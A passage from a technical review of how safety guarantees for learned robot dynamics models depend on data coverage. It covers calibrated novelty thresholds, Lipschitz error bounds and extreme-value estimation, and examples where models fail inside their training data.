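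How well the threshold works therefore has to be measured. The simulated car moves at constant speed and is controlled only by steering. Its true dynamics are known, so a grid calculation can determine from which states failure can be avoided. The training data were 1,000 trajectories that never entered the failure region. Seo and colleagues built the filter with the calibrated threshold, then with that threshold raised and lowered by 0.3, and compared each version's results with the grid calculation.

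| Threshold | Safe states judged safe (true-positive rate) | Unsafe states judged unsafe (true-negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Calibrated | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Raised by 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

With the raised threshold, the filter judged 57% of the unsafe states safe. Lowering the threshold made it recognize eight percentage points fewer of the safe states and only one point more of the unsafe ones. The calibrated threshold did well on both safe and unsafe states, but calibration guaranteed only that the detector would seldom reject familiar data. The filter also caught unsafe states because the detector's score happened to separate the failure region from the data. With a density estimator that was calibrated on the same held-out trajectories but scored compressed images without actions, the filter recognized only 56% of the unsafe states. The test was also favourable,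 because the failure region was designed to coincide with the region without data.

### Low density in one set of coordinates is high density in another

For a density estimator, the natural cut-off keeps the densest region that holds, say, 95% of the data. Which region this is depends on how the engineer writes the state down. Suppose a vehicle's speed x is uniform on [0, 1]. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no speed is less typical than another. A second engineer records kinetic energy instead, in units that make it y = x². The density of y is

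1/(2√y),

which is lowest at y = 1. Cutting off the 5% of the data with the lowest density now removes the speeds above 0.95. A third engineer records z = √x, whose density is 2z, and the same rule removes the speeds below 0.05. All three have the same recordings and know the density exactly.

The differences come from the same stretching factor that enters the density of a normalizing flow. A change of units stretches all points equally and preserves the ranking, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can reorder it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the ranking can take any order. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible recoding of the data makes the density at each point equal that score. The recoding only has to change one coordinate.

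Conformal calibration can't determine which coordinates are right, because its guarantee holds in all of them. Many sets contain 95% of a standard Gaussian, including the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, everything below 1.645, and everything except a narrow slice around zero. All of them would reject 5% of familiar data.

The support doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since a point with zero density in one coordinate system has zero density in all of them. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that deep density models spread some probability over the whole input space, so in practice a detector has to set its cut-off at a positive density, which does depend on the coordinates. They suggest scoring points by the ratio between the density of the data and the density of the anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.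 This method requires a guess about how anomalies are distributed. Using the data density alone amounts to guessing that they are uniform in whatever coordinates the recordings use.

### Guarantees for a set estimated from samples

Some methods skip the dynamics model and calibrate an estimate of the reachable set directly. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model to remove noise from recorded states and uses its error as a novelty score. For each time step, the method tries a list of thresholds and uses a statistical test to check whether the set of states scoring below each one misses too many states. It keeps the smallest threshold that passes.

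Their guarantee contains two probabilities. The inner one, α, limits the share of states drawn from the sampling distribution at a given step that fall outside the estimated set. The outer one, δ, is the chance that the calibration data were unrepresentative and the inner limit fails at some step. They use α = 0.1% and δ = 20%, so one calibration in five may break the limit. Because α applies to each step separately, up to 5% of trajectories could leave the estimated sets at some point over 50 steps.

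If the starting density is at least c₀ everywhere and the dynamics stretch volumes by at most J, the bound α on the missed probability also limits the average missed volume to αJ/c₀. For uniformly distributed starts, this limit is 0.1% of the starting volume times J. The bound requires starting states from everywhere in the initial set, so it doesn't cover starts that the recordings left out. It also limits only the total missed volume, so a thin missed sliver can still extend into the failure states.

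### Allowing for a shift of limited size

All these guarantees assume that the new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists several ways to relax this assumption, including reweighting the calibration data to resemble the new conditions and adjusting the threshold during operation. Reweighting can't help when a trajectory leaves the covered region, because there are no calibration data outside it to reweight.

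Hashemi and his co-authors allow the distribution to shift between calibration and use by up to a chosen amount β. One way to measure the shift is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An event with probability 95% during calibration then has probability at least 95% − β in use, or 80% if β is 0.15. Guaranteeing 95% in use would require calibrating at 110%, which is impossible, so the permitted failure rate α has to be larger than β.

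They tested this by training a network to predict whole trajectories, computing its reachable set, and widening that set by a calibrated bound on the prediction error. They then increased the random noise in the simulated system so that the new trajectories differed from the calibration data by slightly less than the allowed shift.

| System | Required confidence | Allowed shift β | Errors within the bound, with allowance | Errors within the bound, without |
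|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.15 | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 70% | 0.25 | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the allowance, the error bound missed its target every time. The quadcopter's reachable sets still contained all 10,000 test trajectories because they had enough slack, but the sets for the oscillator, an unstable system with two state variables, contained only 56.5% of the test trajectories.

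The difficulty is knowing β. Hashemi and colleagues admit that it is usually unknown in practice and has to be estimated, for which they used 300,000 trajectories. They could simulate the shifted system at will, whereas an engineer who wants a guarantee before deployment has no such data. A new controller can also make the shift as large as possible. If it always picks slightly different actions from the old one, no new trajectory of state-action pairs matches an old one exactly, and the total variation distance between the two sets of trajectories is 1, however small the differences. (The calibration only needs the shift in the error scores, which may be smaller but is no easier to know in advance.)

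Ignoring the shift can produce a guarantee that looks precise but is wrong. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on two systems, calibrated methods could keep returning narrow reachable sets outside the training data even when those sets no longer contained the true trajectory.

### Why coverage is not a probability of safety

A calibrated probability describes a randomly drawn start, but a verifier's claim must hold for every start in a set. In the running example, suppose the starts are uniform on [−0.84, 0.84]. The true system stays inside the data forever from 95.2% of them, so the statement "at least 95% of trajectories stay covered" is true. Yet the system leaves the data from every start more than 0.8 from zero. In use, a person or a disturbance may determine the start, and those starts need not be uniformly distributed.

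Coverage also differs from safety, since a trajectory can hit an obstacle while covered or be uncovered without causing harm. Under strict conditions, a bound on departures still limits failures. If a verifier has proved that every trajectory is safe for as long as it stays in D, a failure within the horizon can only happen at or after a departure, so the probability of failure is at most the probability of departure.

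For this to hold, the model's error bound must be valid everywhere in D, and the calibration must count a run as covered only if all its steps are. The calibration runs must also come from the real machine under the controller in the proof, not from older recordings under a different one. An engineer who has such runs can get the same kind of bound without a model by counting how many of them failed.

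## When does closeness to the data bound the model's error?

Proving that trajectories stay in D requires an upper bound ε on the model's one-step error in D. Recordings give the error only at finitely many pairs, so an engineer has to assume something about how fast the error can change between them. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) explains that some assumption is unavoidable because even a slight change of controller can lead to drastically different behaviour in a discontinuous system. The usual assumption is that the function has a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Ld.

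Knuth and colleagues apply this assumption to the error f − g. Take any pair (x, u) in D and let (x̄, ū) be the nearest training pair. Adding and subtracting the error at the training pair, and then using the triangle inequality, gives

‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖ ≤ L ‖(x, u) − (x̄, ū)‖ + ‖f(x̄, ū) − g(x̄, ū)‖.

The distance on the right is at most the dispersion b, the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest training point. The last term is at most e, the largest training error in D. So the model error bound is

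ε = Lb + e.

An example in the paper fits a straight line to slightly curved dynamics, for a single state between −1 and 2. There L is 0.1919, b is 0.3633 and e is 0.1161, so ε = Lb + e = 0.0697 + 0.1161, or about 0.186. The gaps between data points contribute the 0.0697, more than a third of the bound.

L can be small even if the machine reacts strongly to its inputs, because L describes only the error. In the running example, the next state changes by up to 1.8 per unit of distance between pairs, but f − g is zero throughout D, so L is zero there. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) starts from a cruder bound that treats f and g separately. If both have the same Lipschitz constant and the network reproduces its recordings, the error is at most twice that constant times the distance to the nearest recording, plus the largest possible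 measurement noise. In the example, this would allow an error of 3.6 per unit of distance. The crude bound can still be useful, since an engineer may know a limit on f's constant from physics and can compute one for g from the network's weights.

An L that holds on D need not hold for pairs outside D. In the running example, the error grows by 1.5 per unit of distance beyond |x| = 1, but an engineer who measured L inside D and applied it outside would conclude that g is exact everywhere.

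### Why one nearby data point can be enough

Knuth and colleagues keep the true state in D by planning within the eroded region, the part of D at least ε from its edge. If D is the union of balls of radius r around the training points, a pair is in the eroded region when it lies within r − ε of a training point. This test works only if r is larger than ε, but ε depends on r.

Points on the edge of D can be a distance r from the data, so ε can be as large as Lr + e. Requiring r > Lr + e gives

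r > e / (1 − L), with L < 1.

If L is 1 or more, the error bound grows at least as fast as the balls do, and enlarging them never helps.

Suppose L = 0.2 and e = 0.04, so that r must exceed 0.05. With r = 0.1, ε is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, and a pair must lie within 0.04 of a data point. With r = 0.2, ε rises only to 0.08 and the permitted distance grows to 0.12. However, the engineer has to estimate L again on the region covered by the larger balls. If L were 0.7 there, ε would be 0.18 and the permitted distance would shrink to 0.02.

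Knuth and colleagues search for r by trial, picking a radius, estimating L on the resulting region and computing ε. If r isn't larger than ε, they set r slightly above ε and try again, and they give up if L reaches 1. Because e is the largest error at any training point in D, leaving out the balls around badly fitted training points can reduce e only if those points also lie outside all the remaining balls.

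A single ε for the whole region gives an unnecessarily loose bound where the model fits well. Chou and colleagues instead add each training point's error to L times the distance from that point, and use the smallest sum as the bound. With L = 0.2, a pair 0.03 away from a training point with error 0.01 gets a bound of 0.016 instead of 0.06. They also train the network with a penalty on the steepest change in error between data points, which lowers L.

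The distance term matters even inside D. In one comparison, Chou and colleagues dropped it and used only the largest training error as the bound. They planned motions inside D for a simulated rope with 22 state coordinates, and in six of ten runs the rope strayed further from the plan than this bound implied. When they included the distance term, the rope always stayed within the deviation that the bound implied.

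### Estimating how fast the error changes

Since f is unknown, L has to be estimated from samples. But *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that f could always change most steeply at an input nobody has sampled.

 

That paper concludes that samples can give a lower confidence bound on L but not an upper one. For example, if the error has a sharp bump confined to a hundred-thousandth of D, 1,000 random samples will all miss it 99% of the time. An upper estimate therefore needs a further assumption about how the steepest slopes are distributed.

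Knuth and colleagues take theirs from *extreme value theory*, which describes the largest values in random samples. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) compares its main theorem to the central limit theorem, with maxima in place of averages. The method, which goes back to work by Wood and Zhang in 1996, draws many random pairs of points from D. For each pair of points, it divides the change in f − g by the distance between them, and it records the largest of these slopes. Repeating this gives a list of maxima. As the number of slopes behind each maximum grows, the distribution of the maxima can approach only three families, called Fréchet, Gumbel and reverse Weibull. In the reverse Weibull family, the probability that the largest slope is at most w is

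exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w < γ, and 1 for w ≥ γ.

Here α and β set the scale and shape, and γ is the highest possible slope, so the fitted γ estimates L. They add a safety margin based on the standard error of the fit and the chosen confidence level. For 97.5% confidence, the margin is 1.96 standard errors. On their two-dimensional test system, the estimate was 0.117 and the margin was 0.0007.

The method requires the limiting distribution of the maxima to belong to the reverse Weibull family. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) argues that it must, because a Lipschitz function has bounded slopes and only this family has a finite upper limit. That doesn't quite follow, since maxima of a bounded quantity can approach the Gumbel family if values near the limit are rare enough. There may also be no limiting distribution, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*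 (2018), which uses the same method on classifiers, states the existence of one as a condition. *SCORE* (2026), which applies the theory to the stability of control systems, derives the Weibull form from an explicit condition on how a function behaves near its maximum.

Knuth and colleagues check the family with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the observed maxima depart from the fitted curve. Their p-values ranged from 0.37 to 0.58, well above their 0.05 threshold for rejecting the fit. But passing the test only means that the observed maxima are consistent with the curve, and γ usually lies beyond the largest of them.

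Even with the right distribution family, the stated confidence holds only as the number of slopes used to compute each maximum goes to infinity. *Extreme Binary Classification* warns that the shape estimate may be unstable in small samples in the reverse Weibull case. Knuth and colleagues had only 275 samples for estimating L for the robot arm.

The samples must also be independent. Those 275 samples and the 2,475 training samples together made up one data set, recorded along continuous expert trajectories and at random perturbations around them. Neighbouring points on a trajectory are not independent, so the 275 samples may not be either. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests using the same estimator on existing recordings of transitions, which would have the same problem.

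Finally, the true dynamics must be deterministic. If noise shifts a measured next state by 0.001 and two inputs are 0.0001 apart, the noise alone produces a slope of 10, and this slope grows without limit as the inputs get closer.

### Stopping errors from adding up

The bound ε covers one step, but a controller that follows a fixed list of actions carries each error into the next step. *ATLAS* (2026) proves that after T steps the prediction error is at most

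ε (1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λᵀ⁻¹),

where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the model with respect to the state. In the running example Λ is 1.5, so an ε of 0.01 allows an error of 1.13 after ten steps, which is more than the distance from zero to the edge of D. *SAD-Flower* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to build a safety margin into its plans. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) lets the one-step uncertainty vary from place to place, so a path through well-known states accumulates less of it.

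Knuth and colleagues prevent the accumulation with their one-step feedback, which keeps the deviation at each step within ε however long the plan. Their model has the form

g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)u,

where g₀ and g₁ may be nonlinear in the state but the action enters linearly. After measuring the actual state x̃, the controller solves

g₀(x̃) + g₁(x̃)ũ = planned next state

for the corrected action ũ.

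The correction has to stay within the machine's limits. Suppose ε is 0.05 in the running example. A state error of 0.05 would grow to 0.075 one step later, so the controller may have to change the action by 0.075 to cancel it. The machine allows actions up to 0.4, so a plan can only use actions up to 0.325. For a general model, the planner bounds the correction using Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁.

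The guarantee now depends on three constants, for f − g, g₀ and g₁. With 97.5% confidence in each and independent samples, the overall confidence is 0.975³, or 92.7%. Without independence, it would still be at least 92.5%. This confidence applies to the estimates, not to each run, so if all three estimates are high enough, they are high enough for every plan. Since the weights of g are known, software could in principle bound its two constants with certainty, but the tightest method available could not handle networks as large as the paper's.

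The one-step correction generally needs at least as many controls as state variables. A motor that pushes a cart sets only one force, which can't correct both the cart's position and its speed in a single step. The test systems avoid this problem by treating velocities as actions. For instance, the arm's state is seven joint angles, and the controller commands seven joint velocities. The quadrotor model has six inputs, although a real quadrotor has only four rotors. Chou and colleagues remove the requirement by using a controller that gradually pulls the machine back towards its plan.

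Knuth and colleagues' coverage check also seems to have a gap. They check only that D contains a ball of radius ε around the planned pair. In the running example, ε is 0.05, but feedback can leave the executed pair 0.05 away from the plan in state and 0.075 away in action, a combined distance of 0.09. The executed pair could therefore lie outside D, where their proof has no error bound. Chou and colleagues close the gap by subtracting both the deviation in state and the size of the correction to the action, here 0.125 in total.

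A verifier that receives a fixed controller can't add corrections, so it has to widen the reachable set by ε at every step. Whether the deviations accumulate depends on the closed loop. In the running example, the next state is 0.5x when |x| is at most 0.4. Each step halves the deviation and adds at most ε, so the true and predicted trajectories never differ by more than 2ε while both stay in that range. When |x| exceeds 0.4, the action is at its limit, and each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 and adds at most ε.

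Berkenkamp and colleagues certify a fixed controller using a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. They check that the function decreases in one step from each state on a grid, instead of following trajectories step by step. The decrease must be large enough to allow for the model's uncertainty and the spacing of the grid.

### How the bound did in simulation

Knuth and colleagues built these checks into a planner called LMTD-RRT. LMTD stands for "Learned Models in Trusted Domains", and RRT is a standard method of growing a search tree from random samples. The planner adds a step to the tree only if the pair passes the coverage test, a correction exists, and the ball of radius ε around the next state is free of obstacles. They compared it with an unconstrained planner that skips the coverage and correction tests.

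They ran both planners between random starts and goals and executed the plans with feedback on the simulated true dynamics. To favour the unconstrained planner, they ran it with two models, one trained on extra data, and kept the smaller error. The table gives the largest distance from the plan during a run.

| System | Runs | Bound ε | LMTD-RRT, average | LMTD-RRT, worst | Unconstrained, average | Unconstrained, worst |
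|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.099 | 0.199 | 8.75 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 0.134 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 10.59 | 153.26 |
| Robot arm | 25 | 0.111 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 1.265 |

LMTD-RRT stayed within its bound in every run. (The paper's text gives the quadrotor's worst deviation as 0.011 rather than 0.008, which is still far below the bound.) The unconstrained planner's average deviation on the arm was also below the bound of 0.111, but its worst run was more than eleven times the bound, so the average does not show the failures that a safety guarantee has to exclude.

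In tests of the planner with obstacles, the quadrotor never collided in 500 plans. The arm didn't collide in 20 plans that moved it from below a table to above it, and its largest deviation was 0.107, within the bound of 0.111. However, the arm's clearance was checked only at random configurations near the plan, which doesn't guarantee that the whole surrounding ball is free of obstacles.

Restricting the search to the data sometimes made planning faster. For the quadrotor, LMTD-RRT took 100 seconds on average, compared with 15 minutes for the unconstrained planner. But for the arm, the unconstrained planner was about nine times faster than LMTD-RRT, possibly because it exploited wrong predictions outside D.

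These results depend on favourable conditions. The simulated dynamics were deterministic, and the quadrotor experiment used 9 million training pairs spread evenly over their range. The quadrotor has six state and six action coordinates, so a grid with just four values per coordinate would need more pairs than that. Halving the dispersion in twelve coordinates takes about 2¹², or 4,096, times as many samples.

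### Gaussian processes and splines

A *Gaussian process* is a model that returns a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for each input, with σ small near the data and larger in the gaps. It computes both from the recordings and a kernel, which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a bound of the form

‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖ ≤ βσ(x, u),

which holds for all pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ, for some number β.

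Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive such a bound as the sum of a term for missing data and a term for noise in the recordings. The missing-data term is B times a version of σ, where B limits the size and roughness of f as measured by the kernel.

With one noiseless data point and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, σ at distance d is √(1 − exp(−d²)). At d = 0.1 this is 0.0998, so the bound near the data is almost exactly Bd, and B acts as a Lipschitz constant. Far from the data, σ approaches 1 and the bound levels off at B, whereas a Lipschitz bound keeps growing. The bound can level off only because B already limits f everywhere.

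An engineer therefore has to know B and choose a suitable kernel, which is no easier than knowing L. The widely used Gaussian kernel gives no finite B for any nonzero polynomial, which rules out even the dynamics 1.5x + u. One remedy, used by Berkenkamp and colleagues, is to learn only the difference between the machine and an approximate model, but that model must already be known. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) instead estimates Lipschitz constants from the Gaussian process's distribution, so the result depends on that distribution describing f well.

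Gaussian processes have a clear advantage when recordings are noisy, since noise makes the slope-based estimate of L useless. The bounds of Teutsch and colleagues cover several kinds of noise, including noise for which only the mean and a limit on the variance are known. But an exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with one row and one column per sample, which would take up about 650 terabytes for the quadrotor's 9 million samples. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) avoids this by approximating the process with a linear regression on trigonometric functions of the input.

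Knuth and colleagues object that the uncertainty of a Gaussian process grows without limit over a long plan unless a feedback controller is already known. A Lipschitz bound also grows without limit when there is no feedback. Their method handles long plans because of its one-step correction, which in principle could also work with a Gaussian process.

Assuming that f is smoother can tighten the bound without using probabilities. Ataei and colleagues combine networks that have a fixed Lipschitz constant with *splines*, curves made of polynomial pieces joined at chosen data points. If straight pieces join exact data points a distance h apart, and the slope of the true function changes by at most M per unit of distance, the error is at most Mh²/8. Halving h cuts this bound to a quarter, but only halves the distance term in a Lipschitz bound.

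Using the method to model other agents' unknown motion in a collision-avoidance task reduced the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%. The safety condition still depends on the assumed Lipschitz constant and error bound being valid.

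## Why can a model be wrong even inside its training data?

A model's prediction for a state-action pair can be inaccurate even when the training data covers that pair. The Lipschitz bound lets us infer accuracy from coverage, but only for machines and data that meet its conditions. For a whole trajectory, the inference needs every premise in this table.

| Premise | What can make it false |
|---|---|
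| The pair really is covered | Data that only seem to cover it, or a detector that misjudges it |
| The state and action determine the next state | An unmeasured variable, such as a payload |
| The machine behaves as it did during the recordings | Wear, repairs or a new surface |
| The model fits the recordings near the pair | A low average error that hides a large local one |
| The error changes little between those recordings and the pair | A jump in the dynamics, such as contact |
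| Small errors at each step stay small | Predictions that become the model's next inputs |

A coverage test checks only the premise that the pair is covered, and it can get even that wrong.

### A jump between two recordings

When a robot's foot hits the floor, its velocity changes almost instantly. A similar jump in the running example could come from a latch that releases at x = 0.495 and adds 0.3 to the next state from there upwards. Suppose the recordings are dense except for a gap between 0.49 and 0.51. A network can fit them all exactly by spreading the jump over the gap:

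g(x, u) = 1.5x + u + 15 ReLU(x − 0.49) − 15 ReLU(x − 0.51).

Under the usual controller, u = −clip(x, −0.4, 0.4), this model maps the interval [−0.5, 0.5] into itself, so a verifier that assumes no model error proves safety for every horizon. But the true system, starting from 0.495, goes to 0.64, 0.86 and 1.20, and fails at step 4. The same happens from every start between 0.495 and 0.5, although no state in the gap is more than 0.01 from a recorded one.

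The model's largest error is 0.225, just above the latch point. The root-mean-square error is only 0.011 over states spread evenly between −1 and 1, and zero on the training data. More recordings would narrow the gap and reduce the root-mean-square error, but the largest error would never fall below 0.15, because the network's output is continuous and must be off by at least half the jump on one side of the latch point or the other.

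Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, measured this effect on a simulated die thrown onto a floor. They varied the stiffness of the contact, which controls how abruptly the die's velocity changes on impact. Increasing the training data from 50 throws to 5,000 cut the gap between test and training error more than 100-fold at the two softer settings, but less than 10-fold at the stiffest. In predicting whole throws, networks trained on 5,000 of the stiffest throws were less accurate than networks trained on 50 of the softest. Some of the error came from noise in the measurements. Even the simulator that produced the data, when given the same noisy measurements, made about half as much error as the networks did on the stiffest training data. But even at the stiffest setting the die sank 12 mm into the floor, more than a tenth of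 its width, so real contact is usually more abrupt than the contact simulated here.

The choice of loss function can make this worse. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) argues that mean squared error fails to capture the sudden jumps in a model's error at contact, and replaces it with a loss based on a distribution that allows occasional large errors. It also makes its networks smooth on purpose, because smoothness helps a planner more than physical accuracy does. An engineer may therefore have good reason to use a model that is wrong at contact, as long as nobody treats its average error as a bound on its error.

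Other methods avoid making a network reproduce the jump. Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, learn smooth functions, such as the distance between two bodies, and obtain the jump from the laws of contact. They report realistic impacts after training on 60 seconds of real data. The models discussed in *FlashNeRD* (Ataei, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) leave collision detection to ordinary geometric code and learn the rest of the robot's dynamics. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) infers whether there is contact and gives the result to the network as an input.

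### One pair with several outcomes

Suppose half the recordings in the running example come from runs with a payload that nobody logged, and the payload halves the effect of every action. The next state is 1.5x + u without the payload and 1.5x + 0.5u with it. A model trained to minimize mean squared error predicts the average, 1.5x + 0.75u, which is wrong in both cases.

This averaged model maps [−0.6, 0.6] into itself under the usual controller. But with the payload, the true system's state goes from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.85, 1.075 and 1.41, and then the system fails. More recordings would only give the same average. At an action of 0.4, the two true outcomes are 0.2 apart, so any model given only the state and action must be wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them.

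In this case, you can find the problem in the training data by looking at the largest errors instead of the mean. With the correct ε of 0.1, the verifier would reject the start at 0.6. But if no recorded run had carried the payload, the model would fit its data perfectly, and you could not find the problem in that data.

Disagreement within an ensemble does not reveal the error, because every member trained on these recordings tends towards the same average. Singh (2026) argues more generally in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* that disagreement reflects at most the uncertainty about a model's parameters and cannot show that the model is of the wrong kind.

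Many dynamics models also output a variance, which ought to be large where one pair has several outcomes. Singh tested this output in the released code of RWM-U, an ensemble model of a four-legged robot, and found that the training had driven it towards zero. The code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and penalizes its squared distance from the true next state y. If μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, the expected penalty is

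(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is always smallest at σ = 0. On synthetic data with known noise, this loss gave a σ 22 times too small, while a standard likelihood loss got it right to within 2% on average. RWM-U's developers had read the low values as a sign that the robot's environment involved little randomness.

Giving the model a history of recent states can help, because a machine's response over the last few steps often shows what it is carrying. Parmar and colleagues used the last 16 states. But the covered region must then consist of histories, and even in the running example, a 16-step history has 32 coordinates.

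### A machine that has changed since the recordings

Wear can make a model wrong even in states its training data covers, as with the delivery drone described earlier. In the running example, the proof for starts in [−0.7, 0.7] still holds if the model's error is at most 0.05, so each action can lose up to an eighth of its strength. If wear reduces that strength by a quarter, the next state from 0.7 is 0.75 instead of the predicted 0.65, and the system fails at step 6.

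No fixed score of state-action pairs can detect such a change. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) compared its own uncertainty score with seventeen others on world models, which are learned dynamics models that often work from camera images. After the world changed, the existing scores barely moved or moved in the wrong direction. The new score detected the change, but only with observations from the changed world, so it would not help in a proof completed beforehand.

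### Accurate steps and inaccurate trajectories

Suppose a model of the running example is too low by 0.02 at every step:

g(x, u) = 1.5x + u − 0.02.

From 0.82, under the usual controller, this model predicts 0.81, 0.795 and so on towards zero, and every predicted pair is covered. The true state instead rises to 0.83, 0.845 and beyond. At step 9 the model predicts 0.14, but the true state is 1.57 and the system has failed. Checking that the predicted trajectory stays in the data therefore does not show that the true one does. A verifier that widened its sets by 0.02 at each step would not have accepted this start.

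A model that is more accurate over one step can be much less accurate over many. Singh trained two versions of the same kind of network on recordings of the four-legged robot. The one-step version learned to predict the next state from recorded states, and the multi-step version learned from its own predictions over several steps. The one-step version was slightly more accurate at one step, though only in six of ten episodes. Over 368 steps, its error on held-out data was 5.9 times as large as the multi-step version's, and it did worse in all ten episodes. On two of the episodes, it also did worse than simply predicting the average training state, while the multi-step version did better.

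Parmar and colleagues found a similar reversal with recurrent networks, which use the history. These networks always beat simpler ones at predicting a single step, but did worse over whole throws when the contact was stiff. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that prediction accuracy and usefulness for decisions are separate properties, because a planner can choose the wrong action even when the usual error measures look acceptable.

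### Data that only seem to cover a pair

In the cases so far, the data really did cover the pairs. Now suppose that all recordings come from runs with u = −0.5x, and that |x| is at most 0.8, which keeps the actions within 0.4. Substituting this into the true dynamics gives

next x = 1.5x − 0.5x = x,

so the state never changes in any recording. Every model ax + bu with a − 0.5b = 1 fits perfectly. The true dynamics are one such model, with a = 1.5 and b = 1. Another has a = 1 and b = 0, which means that actions do nothing. A third has a = 0.5 and b = −1, so that actions push the wrong way. Whatever the value of b, the error is

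(b − 1)(u + 0.5x),

which is zero on all the data and grows with distance from the line u = −0.5x.

If the controller is switched off at 0.7, the model with b = 0 predicts that the state will stay at 0.7. The true state goes to 1.05 and then to 1.575, which is a failure. The state 0.7 and the input 0 each occur in the recordings, but never together, so a joint test would catch this pair, provided the covered region stayed close to the line.

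Balls around the recordings also include pairs slightly off the line, where the Lipschitz bound is supposed to limit the error. But the error is zero at every recording, so an engineer who estimates the Lipschitz constant of f − g from these recordings gets L = 0. The true constant for the model with b = 0 is 1.12, so the computed ε is too small.

An ensemble may also fail to reveal this error. If a linear model's coefficients a and b both start at zero, training on any recording changes them in the ratio 1 to −0.5, and training ends at a = 0.8 and b = −0.4. Ensemble members that start close to zero all end up close to this model, so they agree even though they are all wrong.

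Control engineers say that a and b are not *identifiable* from such data. They usually solve this by deliberately varying the actions during recording. One exact recording with an action other than −0.5x would determine both coefficients, but small variations may not be enough when measurements are noisy. If measurements are accurate to 0.01 and the action differs from −0.5x by only 0.02, that recording still leaves b uncertain by 0.5. A neural network can fit far more functions than a model with two coefficients, so it needs such variation throughout the region.

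### Detectors that misjudge what is familiar

A density estimator can rate unfamiliar inputs as more probable than its own training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the log density it gave to images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New photographs from the same collection averaged 3.46 bits, and pictures of house numbers averaged 2.39. A flow trained on pictures of clothing gave a higher density to handwritten digits. Variational autoencoders and a model that generates images pixel by pixel behaved the same way.

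A threshold that accepts most of the photographs would therefore also accept most of the house numbers. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the photographs, so the failure isn't symmetric. It persisted when Nalisnick and colleagues restricted Glow to transformations that stretch space equally everywhere, as VeriFlow does. They attribute it partly to some unfamiliar inputs varying less than the training data and so falling where the modelled density is high. These tests used images with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so they are most relevant to models that work from cameras. They don't show how often a density estimator fails on inputs with a dozen state and action coordinates.

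In high dimension, a convex hull test tends to make the opposite mistake and reject familiar inputs. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) reduced each image to a few numbers and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. They used three image collections, each with 50,000 to a million training images, and three ways of computing the numbers. With 10 numbers per image, 81% to 95% of the test images lay inside the hull. With 20, the share was 12% to 52%, and with 30 it was at most 22%, and zero in several cases.

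A machine's recorded trajectories often lie along curves. Balestriero and colleagues found that even data on a single curve need exponentially more samples as the dimension grows if the curve bends through all the dimensions. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, so six positions and six velocities that vary independently count as twelve dimensions even if the recordings form only a few curves.

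"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" concludes that networks that perform very well are extrapolating nearly all the time, so a prediction outside the convex hull of the training data isn't necessarily bad. But this is evidence about typical performance on test images, and it doesn't give a verifier a bound on the error outside the hull.

### How well do scores track a model's error?

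*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested how closely several scores track the true errors of learned models of two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a hopper. The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if a score ranks the errors in exactly the right order and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to theirs. The first test used recordings from controllers that had not produced the models' training data. The best score, the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions, reached 0.82 for the cheetah and 0.79 for the hopper. Two other published scores reached only 0.03 to 0.36.

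A harder test used controllers trained inside the learned model with no penalty for uncertainty. The experimenters picked the controllers whose results the model overestimated most, then replayed their states and actions in the real simulator. The best correlation fell to 0.61 for the cheetah but stayed at 0.79 for the hopper. The fall is worrying because optimizing a controller against a model tends to lead it to errors that make its results look better, and a verifier may be given a controller trained this way.

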